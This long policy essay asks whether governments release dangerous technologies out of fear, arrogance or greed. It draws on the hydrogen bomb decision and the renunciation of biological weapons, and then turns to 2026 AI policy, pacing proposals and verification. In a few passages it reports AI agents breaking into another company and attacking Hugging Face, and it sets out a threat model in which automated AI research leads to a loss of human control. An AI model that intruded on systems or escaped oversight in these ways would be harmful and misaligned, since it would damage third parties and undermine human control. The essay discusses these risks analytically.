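Such a government might write down how dangerous it thinks the system is, how much danger it will accept and what would change its mind. Nuclear safety offers a precedent. In 1968 the Pentagon required that a nuclear weapon in an accident, such as a plane crash, have at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. Engineers could design to that limit, and critics could argue that it was too loose. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of using talk of an arms race to discard the safety thresholds of the nuclear age.

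People can weigh the risks of a release calmly without putting a number on them. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, wrote in a 2018 report for CNAS that pursuing military superiority would probably increase the risk of losing control of new technologies. He thought that nobody could estimate the increase reliably and that keeping people "in the loop" would help little. He still treated superiority as the main goal, and looked for ways to make accidents rarer and less harmful.

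A minister might instead order a department to keep up with the newest models. Officials then work out how to install each one without anyone deciding whether to. The minister may have weighed the risks carefully when giving the order, but the order still applies to later models that could be far more dangerous.

Responsibility can also be split among so many offices that nobody sees the whole risk. Suppose five offices each check a system for one kind of failure. Each finds a 4 percent chance of disaster and approves, because its limit is 5 percent. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 percent. The head of government might have refused that risk, but no office had the job of calculating it.

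### The hydrogen bomb

The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb is an unusually well-documented case of a government weighing the dangers of a terrible technology against the chance that a rival would get it. The parallel with releasing advanced AI is imperfect because the government was deciding whether to develop a weapon, and nobody feared that the weapon would act on its own.

On 23 September 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Edward Teller and several other physicists, along with Senator Brien McMahon and Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), began pressing for an all-out effort to build the "Super", a bomb 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The AEC consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), who met under Robert Oppenheimer at the end of October.

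The advisers thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. None of the eight members present wanted to make that effort. Six opposed the bomb unconditionally, because its power had no upper limit and it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the bomb. They thought American instruments would probably detect a rival's test, so a pledge might work even without inspectors.

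They didn't oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they asked for more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use and wanted the AEC to study ways of producing more bomb material. In response to the argument about the Soviets, the majority said that an American program wouldn't deter them from building a Super, and that if they used one, the United States could do comparable damage with its large stock of atomic bombs.

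In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, AEC chairman David Lilienthal (1949) told Truman that the five commissioners disagreed about whether to build it. Lilienthal and two others, including Henry Smyth, opposed the bomb. Smyth pointed out that it would be easier to reverse a decision to wait than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls on weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that failed and the military agreed. Dean warned that publicly renouncing the bomb might give the Soviets a monopoly and shake Western Europe's confidence.

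All five agreed that the Soviets could probably build the bomb about as quickly as the United States, and that it might not add much to America's power to retaliate by 1956. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, were more worried about holding back. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, they argued that the Soviets would not hesitate and might see American restraint as a weakness to exploit.

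Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson for a recommendation. They presented it on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who had worked on the question, later wrote that Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When they said yes, Truman replied that the United States had no choice. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but Truman soon cut him off.

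Truman asked about q, the probability that the rival goes first, while his advisers argued mainly about v, the value of coming second. If the rival is certain to go ahead and its success carries no extra danger of disaster (q = 1 and r = 0), the risk threshold is 1 − v. Someone who thinks coming second would be half as good as winning would accept up to a 50 percent risk of disaster. Someone who thinks, as the advisers roughly did, that existing atomic bombs would make second place nearly as safe as winning might put v at 0.95 and accept at most 5 percent. Knowing that the Soviets could build the bomb doesn't settle which value of v is right.

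### How a study became a program

The public heard very little of this. Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) merely directed the AEC to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons. In a letter the same day, Truman (1950) told Lilienthal to find out whether the bomb was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the AEC and the Defense Department.

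That step was less modest than it looked, because the advisers had warned that only a full test would show whether a design worked. The AEC could therefore answer the question only by building the weapon. Officials noticed the problem. In a document quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a policy review that Truman ordered the same day, they asked whether a feasibility study would prejudge the more fundamental decisions, such as whether to stockpile the bomb if a test succeeded.

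In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, according to The New York Review of Books. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviets, which gave Washington another reason to hurry. Eben Ayers, one of Truman's press aides, recorded in his diary that the president said in February there had been no decision to make on the bomb.

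The same thing could happen with an advanced AI. A ministry approves a trial, connects the system to more of its data to make the trial realistic, then retrains its staff. By the time someone asks whether to release the system, much of the ministry depends on it.

### What was learned about the Soviet program

The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's announcement. Andrei Sakharov had proposed a promising design in 1948. The government ordered a more intensive effort on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after the announcement, which may have hastened the order.

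The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1952, with a yield of 10 megatons. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a much weaker device that got part of its energy from fusion. They tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and later a supporter of arms control, asked what would have happened if the United States had followed its advisers and held off on the hydrogen bomb while the Soviets went ahead. He assumed that the Soviet test of 1953 would then have set off an American crash program. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and the United States would have tested one between September 1955 and April 1956. York thought a gap of a few months would hardly matter, since building a stockpile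 after a successful test usually takes years. The United States would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb in the meantime.

York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have taken several years longer, because they would not have had the 1952 American test to encourage them or its fallout to examine for clues. That now looks less certain, since Soviet scientists have said they learned little from the fallout. York also thought there was some chance, well below even, that a delay would have let Eisenhower and Khrushchev agree to do without the weapon.

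In his memoirs, published in 1990, Sakharov wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on either way, which makes an earlier agreement look very unlikely. So Truman was right that the Soviets could build the bomb, and probably right that they would. The advisers may still have been right that the United States could safely wait.

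### Which motives the record supports

The estimate of what the Soviets could do was accurate, so Truman's fear didn't exceed the evidence and wasn't panic in that sense. It is more plausible that fear cut short the search for alternatives. The government took three months to decide, but it never made the secret approach to Moscow that Dean and Strauss had suggested, or the public offer that Fermi and Rabi wanted. Stalin would probably have refused, but the government would have lost little by trying.

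Arrogance is harder to find. Both sides of the debate admitted that the hydrogen bomb might not work, and the design they had in mind did not work. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable one only in 1951. Some supporters may have wanted superiority for its own sake, but Truman seems mainly to have wanted to avoid facing a Soviet weapon that the United States lacked.

Political pressure, which none of the three words covers, also mattered. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman complaining of being "blitzed" by the military, but adds that he seems to have had little real doubt. A calmer president might have spent more than seven minutes with his advisers, but he would probably have made the same decision.

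### The Pentagon's order to move fast

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the American military a standing order to keep pace with the newest AI. In a memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth didn't define it, and might also have meant agreement among the department's offices.

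In either sense, the sentence ranks two risks without estimating them, at least in the unclassified text. It sets no level of danger at which the order would be reversed, and it applies equally to a model that drafts emails and one that helps to plan attacks. Hegseth came close to turning the "Regulation Sacrifice" that Abiri criticizes into official policy.

The memorandum turned the ranking into orders:

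- The department's AI office must arrange to install the latest models within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that aren't set by law. The barriers Hegseth had in mind include testing and certification.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".
- Seven projects, one of them on AI agents for managing battles, must each give a first demonstration within six months.
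- Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Hegseth said in a speech on the strategy that the department now treated such barriers as operational risks, and that "we are blowing up these barriers" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

The department missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and said nothing about how the projects were going, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. But it was using AI on a large scale. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, American forces used Anthropic's Claude, inside a targeting system made by Palantir, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets.

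On 1 May, after its dispute with Anthropic, the department raised the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say it didn't expand its testing capacity to match.

That capacity was already small. By February, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office had lost nearly 100 civilian posts, and troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, traces the changes at the testing office to a May 2025 order. The AI strategy therefore didn't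 cause those cuts, but it demanded more speed when fewer people were left to check the results.

On 5 June President Trump signed a broader order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It also calls for rapid deployment, but it requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and asks for standard testing methods within 120 days. Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump named no office to lead this work and directed no money to it. Several officials share the job, which could mean that none of them feels responsible. Trump also wanted to prevent companies from disabling AI systems the military depends on. If the government failed to notice a fault, the developer alone could no longer stop the system.

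### The case for the order

The Pentagon's defenders have a reasonable case. Emil Michael, who heads its research and engineering, argues that the military has long used too little AI (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the lack of testing, think many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago. A developer has already tested and released the model before the 30 days begin, and the model may well be more reliable than the one it replaces.

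*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes assessments of the June order by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden. Nguyen reads the order as requiring speed and safeguards together. Horowitz finds more continuity than change in it, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the parts about responsibility.

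This case is strongest for ordinary software, where a fault is annoying but someone can fix it the next day. It is much weaker for targeting, because a public release doesn't test a model on targets. Rushing a release may not even save time. Kane and Chaudhry argue that users learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has identified how it fails.

Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that the United States was already ahead, which doesn't read like panic. A country with a lead has some time for tests, so fear of being overtaken within weeks doesn't easily explain the rush. The repeated talk of "dominance" suggests a wish for more than security, though it may be only a slogan. Whatever Hegseth felt, a technician can install the latest model without strong feelings, simply because the order requires it.

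### Counting decisions

The Pentagon's order would also be hard to count, because it could be one decision to release AI or dozens, one for each new model the military installs. Researchers would have to decide which before looking at the cases.

A fair count might include every decision since 1945 in which a government had a written warning that a technology could cause mass harm and believed that a rival was close. Cases of restraint are easy to forget because nothing happens. In December 1958, for example, the magazine *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that the Soviets were already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. The United States had been working on one for years, despite the danger of radiation from a crash. Eisenhower didn't rush to match the supposed Soviet plane, and in 1961 Kennedy canceled the American program.

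Researchers would then judge each motive from minutes, diaries and test reports written before anyone knew the outcome. Ideally, the researchers wouldn't know the outcome either, though that is hard to arrange for a famous disaster.

Nobody seems to have done this. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) says that researchers haven't adequately studied when races between states lead to more or less risk-taking. The closest historical comparison may be *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 Belfer Center study in which Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan examined nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber operations and biotechnology. They found that policymakers in all four fields faced trade-offs between safety and performance, and that safety improved when the government made an organization responsible for it and provided enough resources. By that standard, the Pentagon's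 empty posts are a worse sign than Hegseth's sentence. But Allen and Chan compared whole fields rather than individual decisions, and didn't count motives.

### Why memory favors the claim

Without a count of all dangerous releases, people rely on the cases they remember, which are mostly disasters. Suppose governments make 100 dangerous releases, 30 of them out of panic, arrogance or greed. If 12 of those 30 end in disaster, and 7 of the other 70 do, the three motives explain 30 percent of the releases but 63 percent of the disasters. Someone who studied only the disasters would wrongly conclude that these motives "usually" explain such decisions.

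Hindsight then makes honest errors look like arrogance. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked anesthesiologists to judge the care in cases that had gone wrong. Some cases came in two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. If historians mistook four of the seven other disasters in the example above for arrogance, the three motives would seem to explain 84 percent of the disasters.

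People also judge others' motives more harshly than their own, at least when something has gone wrong. Bertram Malle reviewed 173 studies in 2006 and found little general tendency to explain other people's actions by character and one's own by circumstances, but the tendency did appear for bad events. People are particularly quick to suspect greed. In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner found that people greatly overestimated how much a payment would affect others' willingness to give blood. An American who calls Beijing's AI program greedy and Washington's defensive may be making the same kind of mistake, and so may a Chinese official who thinks the reverse.

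The famous cases had different causes. Reasonable fear started the Manhattan Project, panic and honest error both contributed to the missile gap, arrogance harmed the islanders near Castle Bravo, and a wish for prestige hurried Soyuz 1. The fear behind the hydrogen bomb also mostly fit the evidence. Five cases that people remember because they were dramatic can't show what usually happens.

### What is left of the claim

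A narrower version of the claim is much stronger. In the threshold model, the risk threshold cannot exceed q if testing would make the system safe and the government considers second place no worse than disaster. So if the rival has a 10 percent chance of going first, a government that releases a system with a 20 percent chance of disaster has made a mistake. Greed alone can't explain it, since even a government that saw no value in coming second should accept only a 10 percent risk. The government must have overestimated its rival or underestimated the danger. Panic and arrogance are common causes, but it could also have made an honest error.

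So the claim is most convincing when the rival is far behind, as Germany was on the bomb by 1944 and the Soviet Union was on missiles in 1961. The Soviet Union was not far behind on the atomic bomb, which it built years before the CIA expected. When the rival really is close, a government may release a dangerous system without any of the three motives.

Blaming leaders' characters can hide the pressure that anyone in their position would face. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of those with time to spare, 63 percent stopped to help, compared with 10 percent of those who thought they were late. The kind of faith they had made little difference to whether they stopped. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, too, the opponent's last move seemed to matter more than a player's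 willingness to gamble. These are small studies of individuals, but they suggest that replacing an arrogant minister with a modest one might change less than people hope.

A leader's character still matters. In 1949 all eight scientists at the meeting and three of the five commissioners faced the same Soviet threat as Truman but advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. They disagreed with him mainly about how bad it would be to come second, and leaders' values and temperament affect that judgment. Leaders can also create some of the pressure, for example by telling a rival that they intend to dominate it.

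Rules can make people more careful without improving their character. The Hoover Institution (2026) gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an American organization that began certifying products for safety in the 1890s. Building codes, insurers and retailers adopted its standards, so even greedy manufacturers had to meet them to sell their goods. No insurer or building inspector has similar power over the governments of the United States, China or Russia.

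## Whether rivals can agree to hold back

No outside body can make the United States, China or Russia hold back an advanced AI, so the governments would have to restrain one another. They could agree to wait, or each could wait for fear of what the others would do if it didn't.

### What makes waiting safe

Restraint is easier when both sides see the same danger, when each can check what the other is doing, and when a lead or a deterrent protects whoever waits. These conditions change different numbers in the threshold model.

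Both sides have to see the danger. A government that puts the danger of both its own system and its rival's at 20 percent (p = r = 0.2), with q and v at 0.5, has a threshold of 30 percent, so it releases. If new research convinces it that the danger is 40 percent for both systems, its threshold rises to 35 percent, because the rival's system also looks more dangerous. The danger of its own system is now above the threshold, so it waits.

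If the rival ignored the research and was certain to go ahead, though, the threshold would be 70 percent. The government would then release a system it considered twice as dangerous as before. If the rival believed the research and became half as likely to go ahead, the threshold would fall to about 18 percent. A government that finds evidence of danger therefore has a selfish reason to share it with its rival.

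Verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement, lowers q. Suppose a rival that has promised to wait has a 50 percent chance of cheating, and inspectors would catch four out of five violations in time to stop them. The chance that the rival goes first then falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. With the values from the model's first example, the threshold falls from 30 percent to 6 percent.

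A lead also lowers q, since a rival two years behind can't release first next month. A deterrent raises v, because a country that can still destroy any attacker loses less by coming second. If it loses almost nothing, it can wait even when it is sure the rival won't. The United States did roughly this with biological weapons.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defenses such as vaccines. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

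The germ weapons probably worked. In tests over the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft sprayed agents upwind of small ships carrying caged monkeys, and the results suggested that one plane could infect people across a very large area. Jonathan Tucker's history *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) explains why the US government gave the weapons up anyway. They acted slowly and depended on the weather, so commanders had little use for them. The United States could also already answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anybody used germs on the country, "we'll nuke 'em." The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mainly help countries too poor to build nuclear weapons.

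In 1949, Truman's scientific advisers argued against developing the hydrogen bomb, saying that existing atomic bombs would keep the United States safe enough even if the Soviets built one first. Truman rejected that argument, but Nixon accepted a similar one for biological weapons. He could give them up even if he was sure that the Soviets would carry on, because he thought coming second in germ warfare was nearly as good as coming first.

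The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, and nearly 190 states have joined. But it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make medicines. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how a workforce of tens of thousands prepared plague, smallpox and other diseases for use in war.

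In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak but couldn't prove it, and Meselson himself found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. He changed his mind only after his team went to the city in the early 1990s and mapped where the victims had been, in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. In 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the program.

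Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by passing Moscow false reports of a secret American program. If he is right, these reports raised the Soviet estimate of q. Inspections would have helped the honest side too, by letting it prove that it had stopped.

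The case gives some support to restraint. The United States gave up a working weapon without a deal and was still safe, even though its rival cheated on a huge scale. The case gives less support to treaties, since this one didn't stop a government determined to break it. It is also weak evidence of whether states will give up something they badly want, because American generals didn't much value germ weapons, whereas armies and investors expect a great deal from AI.

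Nixon could also rely on nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that even a superintelligent system would struggle to disarm a nuclear power, the United States, China and Russia could all survive coming second in AI, and each could risk waiting as Nixon did. If Fearon is wrong, they may have no comparable protection.

### Checking an agreement on AI

Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, hid inside a civilian industry, and most AI development is also civilian. But AI training is easier to monitor because chips and power stations are much easier to count than germs. Training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of specialized chips and as much electricity as a city, while anyone can grow bacteria in equipment that also makes vaccines.

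Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an AI model, describes how inspectors could check what AI chips had been used to train. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was training, and its owner would keep a record of the whole training run, including the data and code. Inspectors would choose chips at random, collect their snapshots, and rerun short stretches of the recorded training to see whether they produced the same weights. They would also have to track new chips from the factory so that nobody could build a secret data center.

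That last step is already difficult, because inspectors would need to find the restricted chips smuggled into China. Developers also keep learning to train equally good models with less computing power, so a limit on chips allows better models every year unless the parties keep lowering it.

A promise not to release a system is also harder to verify than a promise not to train one. A ministry that secretly installs a finished model may need few extra chips, and its data center would look much the same from outside. An agreement would therefore probably have to limit training, long before the government in the opening case had a doubtful system ready.

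Governments may also refuse inspections that would work. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and that inspectors might learn the secrets of American drug companies and defense laboratories. AI developers could make both arguments, and the second is probably stronger for AI, because anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole product.

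### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a kind of restraint that doesn't need a treaty. They think a state that rushes to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the executive who told Trump in an advertisement that America must win the "AI War".

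Rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage a state's advanced AI project, as Katzke and Futerman argue, because the project threatens them whether or not the state keeps control of its AI. They could begin with a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run and, if that failed, bomb the data center. If every government knows this, none should attempt such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

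Most of all, they want to deter rivals from handing AI research over entirely to AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. They believe people would then probably lose control of the AI. They think a voluntary halt wouldn't prevent this, because each side would fear the other's secret work and armies want the abilities that are supposed to trigger the halt.

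They argue that this standoff already exists between the AI powers, but that governments should make it more stable. They recommend that states say in advance how they would respond to particular steps, build data centers far from cities, and give rivals some view of what happens inside them.

If the threat worked, it would lower q. In the model's first example, if the threat prevented three out of four dashes by the rival, q would fall from 0.5 to 0.125 and the threshold would fall from 30 percent to 7.5 percent. A government would also gain less from making a dash itself.

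One difficulty is that a rival has to notice a dash for superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can see buildings and chips much better than they can see a new algorithm. Even OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had broken into another company. Spies would also raise false alarms. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is really a dash, and spies flag 80 percent of the dashes but also 10 percent of the ordinary projects. Only about 30 percent of the flagged projects would be dashes, so most acts of sabotage would hit ordinary projects. AI companies leak a lot of information, which should help spies detect a dash but would also help them steal the system.

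Sabotage may also fail. The Stuxnet computer worm, apparently the work of the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and a 2011 study by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons program. An AI developer could keep copies of its model's weights in several places and start again from the latest copy.

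Escalation is the objection I would worry about most. Sabotage has to come before the harm and rely on a guess about what the other side is building, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Bombing a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and a leader might well decide against it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But it didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

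A government that believes a threat of sabotage has a reason to release its system before the sabotage happens, or to move the work somewhere less visible. Either would leave less time for testing.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers together slow, but not halt, the pace at which AI systems become more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown what a more capable group might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

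Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, which developers and governments could take in a different order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in this way.
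2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without checks. Some of this would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

The first step would mainly improve a company's estimate of p, the danger of its own system, because outsiders may find what staff have missed. It would also give competitors a reason to believe the company if it said it had slowed down. The second step would lower q between American companies, and the third would lower it between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did, but the other two steps require partners.

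Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also recommended slowing down, according to a Financial Times story that the Russian state broadcaster Vesti summarized. The idea had never had so much support from the people who would have to carry it out. But none of the company heads wanted to go first, so their support shows only that each would slow down if the others did. They could have taken this position without changing their estimates of q.

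The essay also recommended that Washington not sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and that it act against smuggling and the use of data centers abroad. These measures would lengthen the American lead and so lower the American estimate of q, but recommending them also made the essay easy for Beijing to rebut.

### Beijing and Moscow answer

Two days later, the Chinese commerce ministry called the essay more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The ministry treated one executive's essay as American policy. The state-run Global Times also quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepts that China's cooperation will eventually be needed but is trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian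 of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

Xiang has found a real tension in the plan. Amodei could answer that a lead gives the United States time to be careful, and that a country shouldn't give up its lead before it can verify what the other side is doing. But to Beijing, the offer looks like a request to fall further behind first and negotiate afterward. A Chinese official who fully accepted the danger might still refuse, because the plan would leave China weaker if the talks failed, and so would lower v for China.

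Russia's response was brief. On 13 September Kirill Dmitriev, head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund and a special representative of Putin, wrote on X that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle, according to RT's *Дмитриев назвал невозможным замедление развития ИИ* (2026). Dmitriev deals with foreign investment, so his view may not be government policy. Putin said on 1 October that the world still has to learn to live and work with AI, Vedomosti reported. On 26 November he promised to spread AI through every area of the economy and people's lives, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). None of this suggests that Russia would join a slowdown, though its position matters less than China's while Russia has so few chips.

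### The channel and the accord

Xi Jinping visited the White House in late September. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". (The Trump administration uses the new term for all AI, so it doesn't mean that they had discussed systems far more capable than people.)

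A channel could be quite useful in an accident. If agents escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American networks, Beijing could explain what had happened before Washington took it for an act of war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis. A channel might also correct a badly wrong estimate of q. But talk alone can't prove anything about a secret program, and a government could use the channel to exaggerate its progress, much as Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force. So far there is no public sign that the channel has changed either government's estimate of the other.

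On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

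The accord resembles a weaker form of Amodei's first step. Auditors may find faults and so improve a company's estimate of p, though a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one. The accord has no equivalent of his second step, because the companies didn't promise to slow down. A company that expects a competitor to release first has as much reason to hurry as it had before signing.

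### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. The earlier meetings had produced a promise to improve communication about the risks of AI, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two governments have since described the AI part of the Shenzhen meeting differently.

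The Chinese account is Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and make sure that AI always remains under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The article mentions no agreement about military AI.

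Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement, and that it was among the main achievements of the trip (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Bessent described the agreement in two ways. In one version, people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation should begin without a person involved.

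Those promises are very different, because the second would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had approved the offensive. Even the first may not mean much, depending on how "involved" is defined. One officer working around the clock to check all of the roughly 1,000 targets that AI picked out on the first day of the war with Iran would have had less than a minute and a half for each. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would go further, if Beijing confirms that it made such a promise.

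BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) gives a third version, in which the two leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. It is a weaker source than the other two, and "guardrails" is a vague term.

In his clearest answer on international limits, Trump also opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His opposition rules out the third step of Amodei's plan for now, at least as binding rules. Xi's call for human control sounds more welcoming, but he risks little by making it while Trump is refusing, and he offered no inspections.

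If the military understanding is real, it could lower p for AI that armies use, since a person might stop a mistaken attack. But it doesn't affect q, because both countries could keep the promise and still race to release the most capable system. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies must keep their lead.

### What the leaders agreed with Putin

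Putin joined Trump and Xi the same day for about 70 minutes, the first time that the leaders of the three countries had met in this way. Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, reported that they pledged closer cooperation on AI, among other subjects. The joint declaration contains no such pledge. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points:

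- The three countries will work to reform the United Nations.
- They plan to supply more refined oil products.
- They object to the International Criminal Court abusing its jurisdiction. (The court has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest.)
- They reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and will hold talks on reducing nuclear risks.

The leaders may have talked about AI in private. Trump also met Putin separately, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). But Russia has made no known commitment on AI to the United States or China.

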